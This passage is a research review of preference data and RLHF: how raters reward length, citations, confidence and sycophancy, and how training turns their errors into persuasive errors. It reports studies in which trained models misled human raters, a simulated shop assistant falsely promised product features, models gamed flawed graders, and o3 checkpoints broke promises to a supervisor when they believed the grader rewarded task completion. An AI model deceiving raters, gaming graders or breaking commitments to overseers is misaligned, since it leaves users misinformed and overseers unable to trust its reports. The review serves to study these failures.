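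Experts prefer longer answers less consistently. *SciArena* (2025) reports a coefficient for length of 0.141 on a similar site, also called SciArena, where researchers compare answers about scientific literature. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the site's votes, and the preference for length disappeared after controlling for which models wrote the answers, how much of each answer's content was unique, and how each answer used citations. Longer answers had probably been winning for another reason, such as coming from better models.

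Hou and colleagues found the opposite effect in a second dataset, ResearchQA, where an answer that was one standard deviation longer than the other was 21 percentage points more likely to win. The 31 annotators all had PhDs or were studying for them, but the dataset supplied only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two models. If one model's answers were both longer and better, the analysis could not fully separate the effect of length from that of quality.

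### Citations that nobody opens

Citations are useful to raters who read the sources, but most people in an experiment by Ding and colleagues did not. The researchers randomly assigned 303 people to see answers with no links, one link or five. The links were either relevant or random ones drawn from earlier participants' questions. Both kinds raised trust in the answers, though relevant links raised it more, and five links raised it no more than one.

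Votes on Search Arena show a similar pattern. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI system to compare claims with the pages cited for them in about 800 conversations. Voters rewarded answers almost equally for the number of claims with a supporting citation (coefficient 0.29) and the number with an irrelevant one (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways, but the experiment with random links suggests that the mere presence of a citation has some effect.

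Experts seem harder to impress. *SciArena* reports that the researchers who voted preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou and colleagues found in those votes that an answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the variety of its sources, but fell by 3.5 points for each standard deviation increase in the number of citations. The ResearchQA annotators also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list, a mismatch a reader can notice without opening a source.

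*OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite about the number of citations. In votes on AI-written literature reviews, it was "almost decisive" when the two answers differed clearly. The paper describes the votes but does not try to separate the number of citations from an answer's length or coverage, so the analysis by Hou and colleagues is the better guide. Neither study shows whether the voters opened the sources.

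### Agreement with the user

An answer can also gain approval by telling people they are right. AI researchers call this sycophancy, and the standard reference is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

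Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The truthfulness result needs caution because GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, without an independent check. If a falsehood fooled both the rater and GPT-4, the rater's choice would count as a preference for truth.

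In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one. For each prompt, they produced one answer that corrected the user with an explanation and another that agreed with the user, choosing the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers had not expressed these beliefs themselves, so the experiment measured how well they resisted a persuasive falsehood rather than how much they liked hearing their own views.

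Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* separates users' claims by whether they are valid. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
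|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The pattern that Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF remains, but much of it comes from users who were right. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Some of the contrast with Community Alignment may arise because Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, whereas Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study of differing values. The figures do not cover plainly false factual claims, which would be the most direct test.

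When raters reward agreement with valid claims and most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can predict many labels correctly by learning that agreement is good. It may then reward agreement with users who are wrong.

Raters probably favour sycophantic answers more when the answers agree with their own views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), people judged answers to invented users who held opinions, for example that modern art is lazy. They chose the more sycophantic version only about half the time. Flattery aimed at someone else is easier to recognise, so developers should be most careful with labels from people who rate answers to their own questions.

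### Whether a label records a preference at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether raters always have a preference, for truth or for anything else. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may give an almost unrelated answer months later. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many preference labels arise in these ways, and that developers should identify which ones do before combining them.

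Their evidence comes partly from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale. When the same person scored two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of 683 pairs. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points even though the prompt and answer were identical. The researchers judged that 25 of these cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. These counts cover only contradictory scores, so they do not show that most labels reflect no real preference.

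The inconsistency is not entirely random, so averaging would not fully remove the problem. In a second dataset, which contained harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

This argument is weaker for truth labels, because a factual question has an answer whatever the rater prefers. If a rater marks the wrong answer "the Seine" as correct on Monday and wrong on Thursday, Thursday's label is right, and nobody has to work out which label expresses the rater's real opinion.

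Consistency tests also miss stable mistakes. The scheme that Ghafouri and colleagues propose would treat the label of a rater who always chose the Seine as a genuine preference suitable for training. They acknowledge that their tests also cannot detect a rater who always interprets "helpful" in an unusual way.

The argument applies better to preference labels on factual answers. Ghafouri and colleagues list routine factual answers among the content that gives people little basis for a preference, but they also say that clear differences in quality produce stable preferences. Both can be true, because a rater who has found an error in one answer has a good reason to choose the other, while a rater who hasn't checked either must choose between two plausible texts and is likely to go by visible features such as tone, length or citations.

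In survey research, the pattern of answers changes markedly when people can reply "I don't know", which suggests a partial remedy. Giving raters an option such as "I can't tell which is more accurate" would keep some guesses out of the data, but it would not help with raters who are confidently wrong. It is also unclear how often raters change their minds about facts, because the examples in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper are mostly greetings, opinions and harm ratings.

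### Separating truth from style by regression

To find out how much truth contributes to a preference label, a developer can have someone check the answers independently, then use regression to predict the raters' choices from truth and style together. A simple version is:

log-odds of choosing A = t × (truth of A − truth of B) + c × (extra confidence of A) + l × (extra length of A)

Truth is 1 if the checker found no false claims and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates the weights t, c and l from many comparisons. Suppose that t is 1.0, c is 0.6 and l is 0.5, so truth counts for more than one unit of either confidence or length, but less than one unit of each combined. If a true and a false answer were equally long and confident, raters would choose the true one 73% of the time. If the false answer were one unit more confident and one unit longer, its log-odds of winning would be −1.0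 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.1, and raters would choose it 52% of the time.

The estimate of t depends on how accurate the fact check is. If the checker makes random errors, the estimate will usually be too low, and the estimates for style features may include some of truth's effect. If the checker accepts the same plausible errors as the raters, the estimate of t will be too high, which is the risk in using GPT-4's unverified judgment. Search Arena and SciArena have no independent truth label for each answer, so their coefficients show which features are associated with winning, but not how raters weigh those features against truth. Miroyan and colleagues recommend adding measures of factual accuracy to votes like theirs.

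Like a reward model, a regression also cannot separate truth from style if the two always occur together in the data.

### Changing the style and keeping the facts

A developer can avoid this problem with an experiment that varies the style of an answer but not its content. The developer takes true and false answers, writes a cautious and a confident version of each, and shows each rater only one of the two. The results in the table are invented.

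| | Cautious version | Confident version |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| False answers accepted | 40% | 65% |

Confidence makes raters more willing to accept both true and false answers, but it raises acceptance of false answers more. The gap in acceptance shrinks from 40 points to 25, so raters are worse at telling true answers from false ones. If both rows had risen by 10 points, the gap would have stayed the same, and the developer could deal with the bias by comparing only answers of similar confidence. When the gap shrinks, raters need more time or better evidence.

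It is hard to change an answer's style while keeping its facts fixed. The hidden instructions that Hosking and colleagues used changed the content as well as the tone, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues had an AI model exaggerate one feature of an answer, then rewrite the result without it, so that the model had rewritten both versions. Even so, in their example about exercise, the padded answer includes a recommended 30 minutes a day and an effect on stress hormones, which the short answer leaves out. Hedging also changes the claim itself, because "probably the Loire" is weaker than "the Loire". Someone therefore has to compare the claims in the two versions before raters see them.

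Controlled pairs are worth the effort because they can give different results from ordinary data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 pairs for each feature in which one version exaggerated it. Three people judged every pair. On average, they slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of −0.12 between the features and their choices. Yet in 2,500 ordinary comparisons from a popular training dataset, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Some of those answers may have won because they were better organised or better informed. The ordinary comparisons don't show why an answer won, so a reward model trained on them can learn to favour lists and jargon themselves. Four such models favoured the exaggerated versions, with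 a correlation of +0.36.

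## How training turns rater errors into persuasive errors

The reward models that favoured lists and jargon were only scoring existing answers. When developers train a language model against such scores, it learns to write more of whatever scores well, including persuasive wrong answers. The size of this effect depends more on whether raters' errors follow a pattern than on how many errors they make.

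### Random and systematic errors in training

Suppose raters accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and their mistakes don't depend on how an answer is written. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3. The gap is 0.6, compared with 1 for raters who make no mistakes, so the training signal is weaker but still favours correct answers. The language model cannot exploit the mistakes, because changing how it writes an answer doesn't make a mistake more likely. More labels also make the averages more precise. The share of wrong answers accepted will typically differ from the true 30% by about 5 points in a sample of 100, but by about half a point in a sample of 10,000.

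*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this gap, called J, to estimate how much random error training can tolerate. J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026) of 58 studies of flawed automated rewards. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, which reduced J to 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without the errors. However, a different model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, so a positive J does not guarantee that training will work.

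Systematic errors behave differently. A simplified reward model might score answers like this:

score = a × truth + b × persuasive style + random error

Truth and persuasive style are each 1 if the answer has the quality and 0 if it doesn't. Raters may not mean to reward style, but if they accept wrong answers more often when those answers have it, b, the weight on style, will be positive. Collecting more labels reduces the random error but not b; it only makes the reward model's estimate of b more exact. The reward model learns b in the same way as a, the weight on truth, even though a reflects something the developer wanted and b reflects the raters' mistakes.

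Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe what happens when a language model trains on a fixed reward with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β is larger when developers optimise harder. If truth and style are unrelated in the original answers, it follows that:

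- training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(βa)
- training multiplies the odds of a persuasive style by exp(βb)

If a = 1, b = 0.8 and β = 2, and the model initially answers a question correctly 50% of the time and persuasively 10% of the time, training raises those rates to 88% and 35%. The model becomes both more truthful and more persuasive, and gains nothing from the random error.

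This assumes that the model sometimes finds the right answer. If it never does, the odds of a correct answer are zero, and multiplying them leaves them at zero, while the odds of a persuasive style still rise. A model with 50% accuracy might get every question right half the time, or it might always get the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. In the second case, training can improve only the style.

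### Higher approval with the same accuracy

Suppose a model of this second kind writes 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct. Raters accept 90% of correct answers, 30% of plainly wrong ones and 80% of persuasive wrong ones. Training raises the share of wrong answers that are persuasive from 10% to 100%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
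| Plainly wrong answers accepted | 135 of 450 | None written |
| Persuasive wrong answers accepted | 40 of 50 | 400 of 500 |
| Approval | 62.5% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 35% | 80% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 72% | 53% |

Half the answers are still correct. The raters judge each type of answer as well as before, but J has fallen from 0.55 to 0.10 because all of the language model's wrong answers are now the type they judge badly.

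A developer who relied on the raters' false positive rate from before training would badly misread the result. If raters still accepted 35% of wrong answers, 85% approval would mean that about 91% of the answers were correct. To avoid this mistake, the developer has to test the raters again on answers from the trained model.

### Experiments with deliberately flawed graders

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these perfectly, so the researchers could add mistakes to its verdicts and still measure true accuracy. They trained two small language models, which improved from about 20% to 90% accuracy when the grader made no mistakes.

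Moderate random errors slowed learning but made little difference to final accuracy. A grader that wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format had the same effect. Even when the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the grader accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them. By about step 50 of 500, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi report that in another run, where the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect grader. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell below 1%.

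The grader's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. The version that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at the start than the version that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate.

These graders were cruder than people, since no human rater accepts every answer that contains a particular word. A confident tone makes a rater more likely to accept a wrong answer but doesn't guarantee it, so training should push a model towards that tone less strongly. But the experiments show that a language model can find and exploit a pattern in a grader's mistakes, even one that was rare in the model's original answers.

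### The 2024 experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this effect on people. For the reading task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model even then. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they trained another 7-billion-parameter model on the two-test reward described earlier.

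Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, rated answers for the reading task, and ten students rated answers for the programming task. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

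| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Very small | Very small | Very small |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Raters worked just as hard on the trained models' answers, using the full three minutes on reading questions as before and spending slightly longer on programs. But the wrong answers had become harder to catch. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing that persuaded one rater. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its rater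 wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

The experiment had limits even before anyone examined its code. The models were small, and nobody tested whether raters would have been fooled as often if they had been given an hour. Both tasks had an answer key hidden from the raters, so the results may not apply to questions without a settled answer. In the programming task, the training reward only imitated human judgment.

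### Missing text in the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem. During training, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. When they had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The language model therefore usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve little except the model's argument for its answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

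Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which could handle the longer text, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference.

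The original researchers' reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say that many companies outside the leading laboratories also cut long texts during training. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. This second point is partly convincing, because preference labels often come from people who haven't checked. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the language model, because that has nothing to do with rater error. The original paper also did not mention the cuts.

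The repaired experiment shows that training on ordinary preferences can improve accuracy. The critics did not repeat the human study, however, so it does not show whether the remaining errors are easy to spot. Suppose the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%. With accuracy up from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would have fallen from 24% to 20%. Users would have been better off overall, even though they had become worse at recognising errors.

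The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. However, the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the reading experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in normal training.

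### Customers who are satisfied too early

Later experiments avoid the problem of missing text by giving the language model the facts and hiding them only from the rater. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays a shop assistant who sees a table of product features. The customer, played by a larger AI model, has to rely on the conversation to decide what to buy. The researchers scored the result 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked a required feature, and up to 1 if the customer got the feature at a good price.

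When customers compared conversations before learning how the purchase turned out, training raised their satisfaction but lowered the true score. Eventually the average score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. For example, the assistant learned to promise an 8K television when none of the televisions were 8K. When customers instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, both satisfaction and the true score rose.

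Liang, Hu and colleagues examined the assistant's claims in more detail in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). After training for immediate satisfaction, the assistant claimed that a product had the desired feature in 67.9% of cases where the table showed it did not, up from 11.8% before training. Where the table had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate what it believed. They concluded that it had mostly not become confused about the facts, but had become less committed to reporting them.

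These were again small models, and the customers were simulated. A sales conversation also gives an assistant an unusually strong incentive to exaggerate. But unlike the reading task, these experiments can separate errors caused by missing information from errors caused by the feedback. The assistant had the correct information and still gave false answers because the feedback rewarded them.

Shapira and colleagues found that publicly available reward models often favour sycophantic answers. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to agree with the user's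 mistake on prompts where agreement scored higher, and more likely to correct it on the others.

### Models that aim for the grader's approval

Much of today's training uses answers that a program can check. This removes the human rater, but the checker can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an AI judge tended to accept answers that began like a piece of reasoning. After training, 94% of the language model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Some flaws do less harm. In another study, unit tests that let some wrong programs through inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

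A more general worry is that models learn to infer what a grader wants and provide it. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves just like a truthful one whenever the grader rewards the truth. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed about their graders. They used versions of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

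The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

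| Share of promises broken | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. In tests on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on. The results changed much less when the researchers instead set users' wishes against those of OpenAI's leadership. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

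The experiment does not show how the released version of o3 behaves, because the versions it tested had no safety training. It also used automated graders, and a model that learned to please them would not necessarily try to please human raters. But Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that found signs of the same tendency in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026). In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

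If models do generalise in this way, a hurried rater who labels a false answer as true could help teach the model to consider what the rater can check, as well as rewarding that answer. No experiment described here tests this directly with human truth labels.

### When preference training improves accuracy

The table compares the reading, programming and shopping experiments by what the language model and its grader could know.

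| Experiment | Could the language model find the answer? | What could the grader see? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, original | Rarely, because most of the passage was missing | Only the argument | Accuracy barely changed |
| Reading, repaired | Yes, from the full passage | The argument and the full passage | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |
| Programming | Sometimes | Results of two simple tests | Accuracy barely changed |
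| Shopping, immediate feedback | Yes, where the table listed the feature | Only the conversation | Customers did worse |
| Shopping, feedback after the purchase | Yes, where the table listed the feature | The conversation and a simulated outcome | Customers did better |

Results improved only where the language model could find the right answer and the grader had evidence of whether it was right. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove a rule, but the pattern fits the formula for the score. The language model's ability determines whether there are any correct answers to reinforce, and the grader's evidence determines how much weight truth gets in the score.

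Developers can partly test the second condition before training by writing a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one to questions with known answers, then checking which the reward model scores higher. The average difference in scores is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, a few wrong answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many with low scores.

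Another option is to mix a small number of reliable verdicts into training. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader on one step in ten and the flawed grader on the rest. This prevented most of the damage in the runs where accuracy had levelled off. In the "python" run, where accuracy had collapsed, they needed the perfect grader on every second step. The model usually kept the habit that fooled the flawed grader but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. For claims that no program can check, the reliable verdicts would have to come from people with enough time and evidence to judge correctly.

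## Expert raters and averaged crowds

Developers who need more reliable verdicts can hire expert raters or average the verdicts of more raters. Averaging removes errors that vary from one rater to the next. Experts can also avoid some errors that most untrained raters would make, if the experts agree on what counts as an error and have time to check.

### Laypeople and fact-checkers on 207 articles

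*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared professional fact-checkers with untrained raters on 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, which were chosen by software that favoured civic and health topics, widely shared posts, and posts likely to be misleading.

Three fact-checkers read each article in full and researched its main claim. In a trial on 20 of the articles, they could spend up to 30 minutes on each. They chose between "true", "misleading", "false" and "not sure". They also rated the article on seven scales, such as accuracy and reliability, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score.

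The fact-checkers' scores correlated at 0.62 on average, with a range of 0.53 to 0.81 between pairs. The scores correlated at 0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on the others. All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7% (Fleiss' kappa = 0.38). On average, two fact-checkers therefore gave the same verdict about 63% of the time, close to the rate between fact-checking outlets.

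The 1,128 lay raters were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. They saw only each article's headline and opening sentence, did no research, and spent an average of 36 seconds per article. Half of them also saw the publisher's web address. Each person rated 20 articles, which gave about 100 ratings per article. The researchers repeatedly drew random crowds of 2 to 26 people, half preferring the Democrats and half the Republicans, and averaged each crowd's scores.

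Among people who saw the publisher, the ratings of a crowd of eight had a 0.58 correlation with the fact-checkers' average score, not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' correlation with one another, 0.62. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66, significantly higher than the fact-checkers' figure. Choosing raters who knew more about politics or reasoned more carefully did not significantly improve the correlation for a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to reach 0.62.

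The crowds did less well at deciding whether a particular article was true. A crowd of 26 correctly judged about 83% of articles when the three fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74% when they were not. Individual raters often misjudged articles even when the crowd did well.

These raters could judge the headlines only by plausibility, which worked fairly well because, as Allen and colleagues note, most of the headlines were implausible. A language model trained to please raters is likely to make errors that sound reasonable, so a similar crowd would probably judge its answers less accurately.

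### How much averaging improves reliability

Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to predict the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single rating. If r is the correlation between two raters and n is the number of raters, then:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.62, the average of three fact-checkers should correlate at 1.86 / 2.24 = 0.83 with the average of three other, equally good fact-checkers. With ten in each group, the correlation would be 0.94, so most of the improvement comes from the first few fact-checkers.

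When raters are less reliable, it takes many more of them to produce an equally reliable average. The crowd workers who rated politicians' statements for Roitero and colleagues had an alpha of about 0.1. If that approximates the reliability of one worker, the average of ten workers' ratings would have a reliability of only 0.53, and it would take about 44 workers to match three fact-checkers.

The formula also helps to show why the lay crowds were not as accurate as the fact-checkers. In the main comparison, Allen and colleagues correlated each crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but correlated the fact-checkers with one another individually. An average contains less random error, so it is easier to correlate with. A fourth fact-checker of the same quality would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.72, not 0.62:

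0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.72

The average rating of the 22 laypeople correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.66. Allen and colleagues also had four professional journalists check the same articles, and their average correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.81. By this fairer comparison, the 22 laypeople did slightly worse than a single fact-checker would be expected to do, and clearly worse than the four journalists. That is still a good result for people who did no research.

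A correlation also does not measure the overall level of the scores. A crowd that rated every article two points too high would have the same correlation as one that rated them all correctly, but would accept far more false articles.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated, so it counts any shared error as reliability. The table compares two hypothetical groups whose members' ratings correlate at 0.62. In the first group, the correlation comes only from the truth, but in the second, half of it comes from a shared error, such as trusting a confident tone.

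| | 1 rater | 3 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, either group | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with truth, no shared error | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with truth, shared error | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

With 100 raters, both groups look almost perfectly reliable, but the second can never get much beyond 0.70.

Majority voting can make a shared error worse. In the earlier training example, raters accepted 30% of plainly wrong answers and 80% of persuasive wrong ones. If 11 such raters vote independently, the majority will accept about 8% of the plainly wrong answers but 99% of the persuasive ones. Training a language model on the majority's verdicts would therefore reward persuasive wrong answers over plainly wrong ones even more strongly than training it on a single rater's.

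### Experts who check claims in news answers

Experts should be harder to fool, but they still have to agree on a standard. *NewsBench* shows how hard that can be. Its developer, Forum AI, evaluates AI systems' answers about politics and current events. Specialists with fact-checking experience developed the standard for the factual part of the test.

An AI model first split each answer into claims. The raters then checked each claim against outside sources, and had the user's question, the full answer and its date. They were to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and true otherwise, even if it was ambiguous.

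At least two specialists labelled each of about 300 test claims, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.39. It had been 0.47 on an earlier set of claims used to develop the standard. Forum AI's experts agreed much more on what type of source an answer cited (0.83) and even on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72).

The raters explained their verdicts, so Forum AI could examine why they differed. The raters mostly agreed about the facts but disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could read the same government statements and still disagree about whether the word "most" is justified.

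Senior experts settled the disputes, so every claim got a single label. When a dispute is about strictness, however, the label depends on how strict the senior expert is. Forum AI does not report how often two senior experts would have agreed.

Forum AI then built an AI judge with web search to apply the standard to more answers. The judge matched the final label on 74% of claims. Only about a fifth of the test claims were false, so calling every claim true would have matched about 80% but caught no errors. The judge scored 0.69 out of 1 on macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives the true and false categories equal weight. The judge's main weakness was rejecting claims that the experts had accepted.

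A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections. In 60% of them, either the judge was right or the claim had a real ambiguity or technical flaw. One claim, for example, was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. After adding the cases where the experts had also marked the claim false, Forum AI estimates that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

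The review shows that experts missed some real errors, but the 60% figure includes ambiguous claims as well as errors. Under Forum AI's standard, ambiguous claims count as true, so the judge was wrong to reject them. Like the Snopes comparison, the review examined only disagreements, so it could not find cases where the judge and the experts were both wrong.

### Errors that specialists miss

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, looked for errors that several raters had all missed in more than 500 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers marked errors in each short section of an answer. In 1,741 sections with at least two raters, pairs of raters gave the same label 85% of the time, but alpha was only 0.15 because almost all the labels were "no error". Raters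 unanimously marked an error in just six sections.

The researchers then had GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, search for errors. They sent 834 sections to other medical experts and, separately, to fact-checkers for a final decision. In most of these sections, the original raters had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. An individual first-round rater had caught only 21% of the errors as judged by the medical experts, and 20% as judged by the fact-checkers. The rate was low for all three groups of raters, including the medical professionals.

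These figures probably make the first-round raters look worse than they were. The later reviewers sometimes counted missing information or faulty citations, which the first-round instructions had largely excluded. They also read comments from GPT-5 and the earlier raters, which may have swayed them. But in 35% of their initial judgments, the medical experts found a major error before reading any comments, so the first-round raters had missed some important errors.

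GPT-5's apparent performance depended heavily on the reference standard. Just 2% of the errors it reported counted as real when Cecil and Freedman used only the labels on which all first-round raters agreed, but 90% did when they added the medical experts' decisions.

Even the medical experts agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Two experts reviewing the same section gave the same verdict 81% of the time, but nearly all their verdicts were "error", so alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05.

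In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured specialists' accuracy more directly by hiding claims with known answers among those the specialists checked. The specialists were PhD students who had published in the relevant field. They wrote research questions, AI systems produced reports answering them, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The hidden claims included 120 with errors planted by the researchers and 23 that were correct. The students knew there would be hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

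The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 correct claims they got right. Research reports are unusually hard to check because a single claim can take hours, so specialists would probably do better on shorter answers. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that second raters from slightly different fields often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy.

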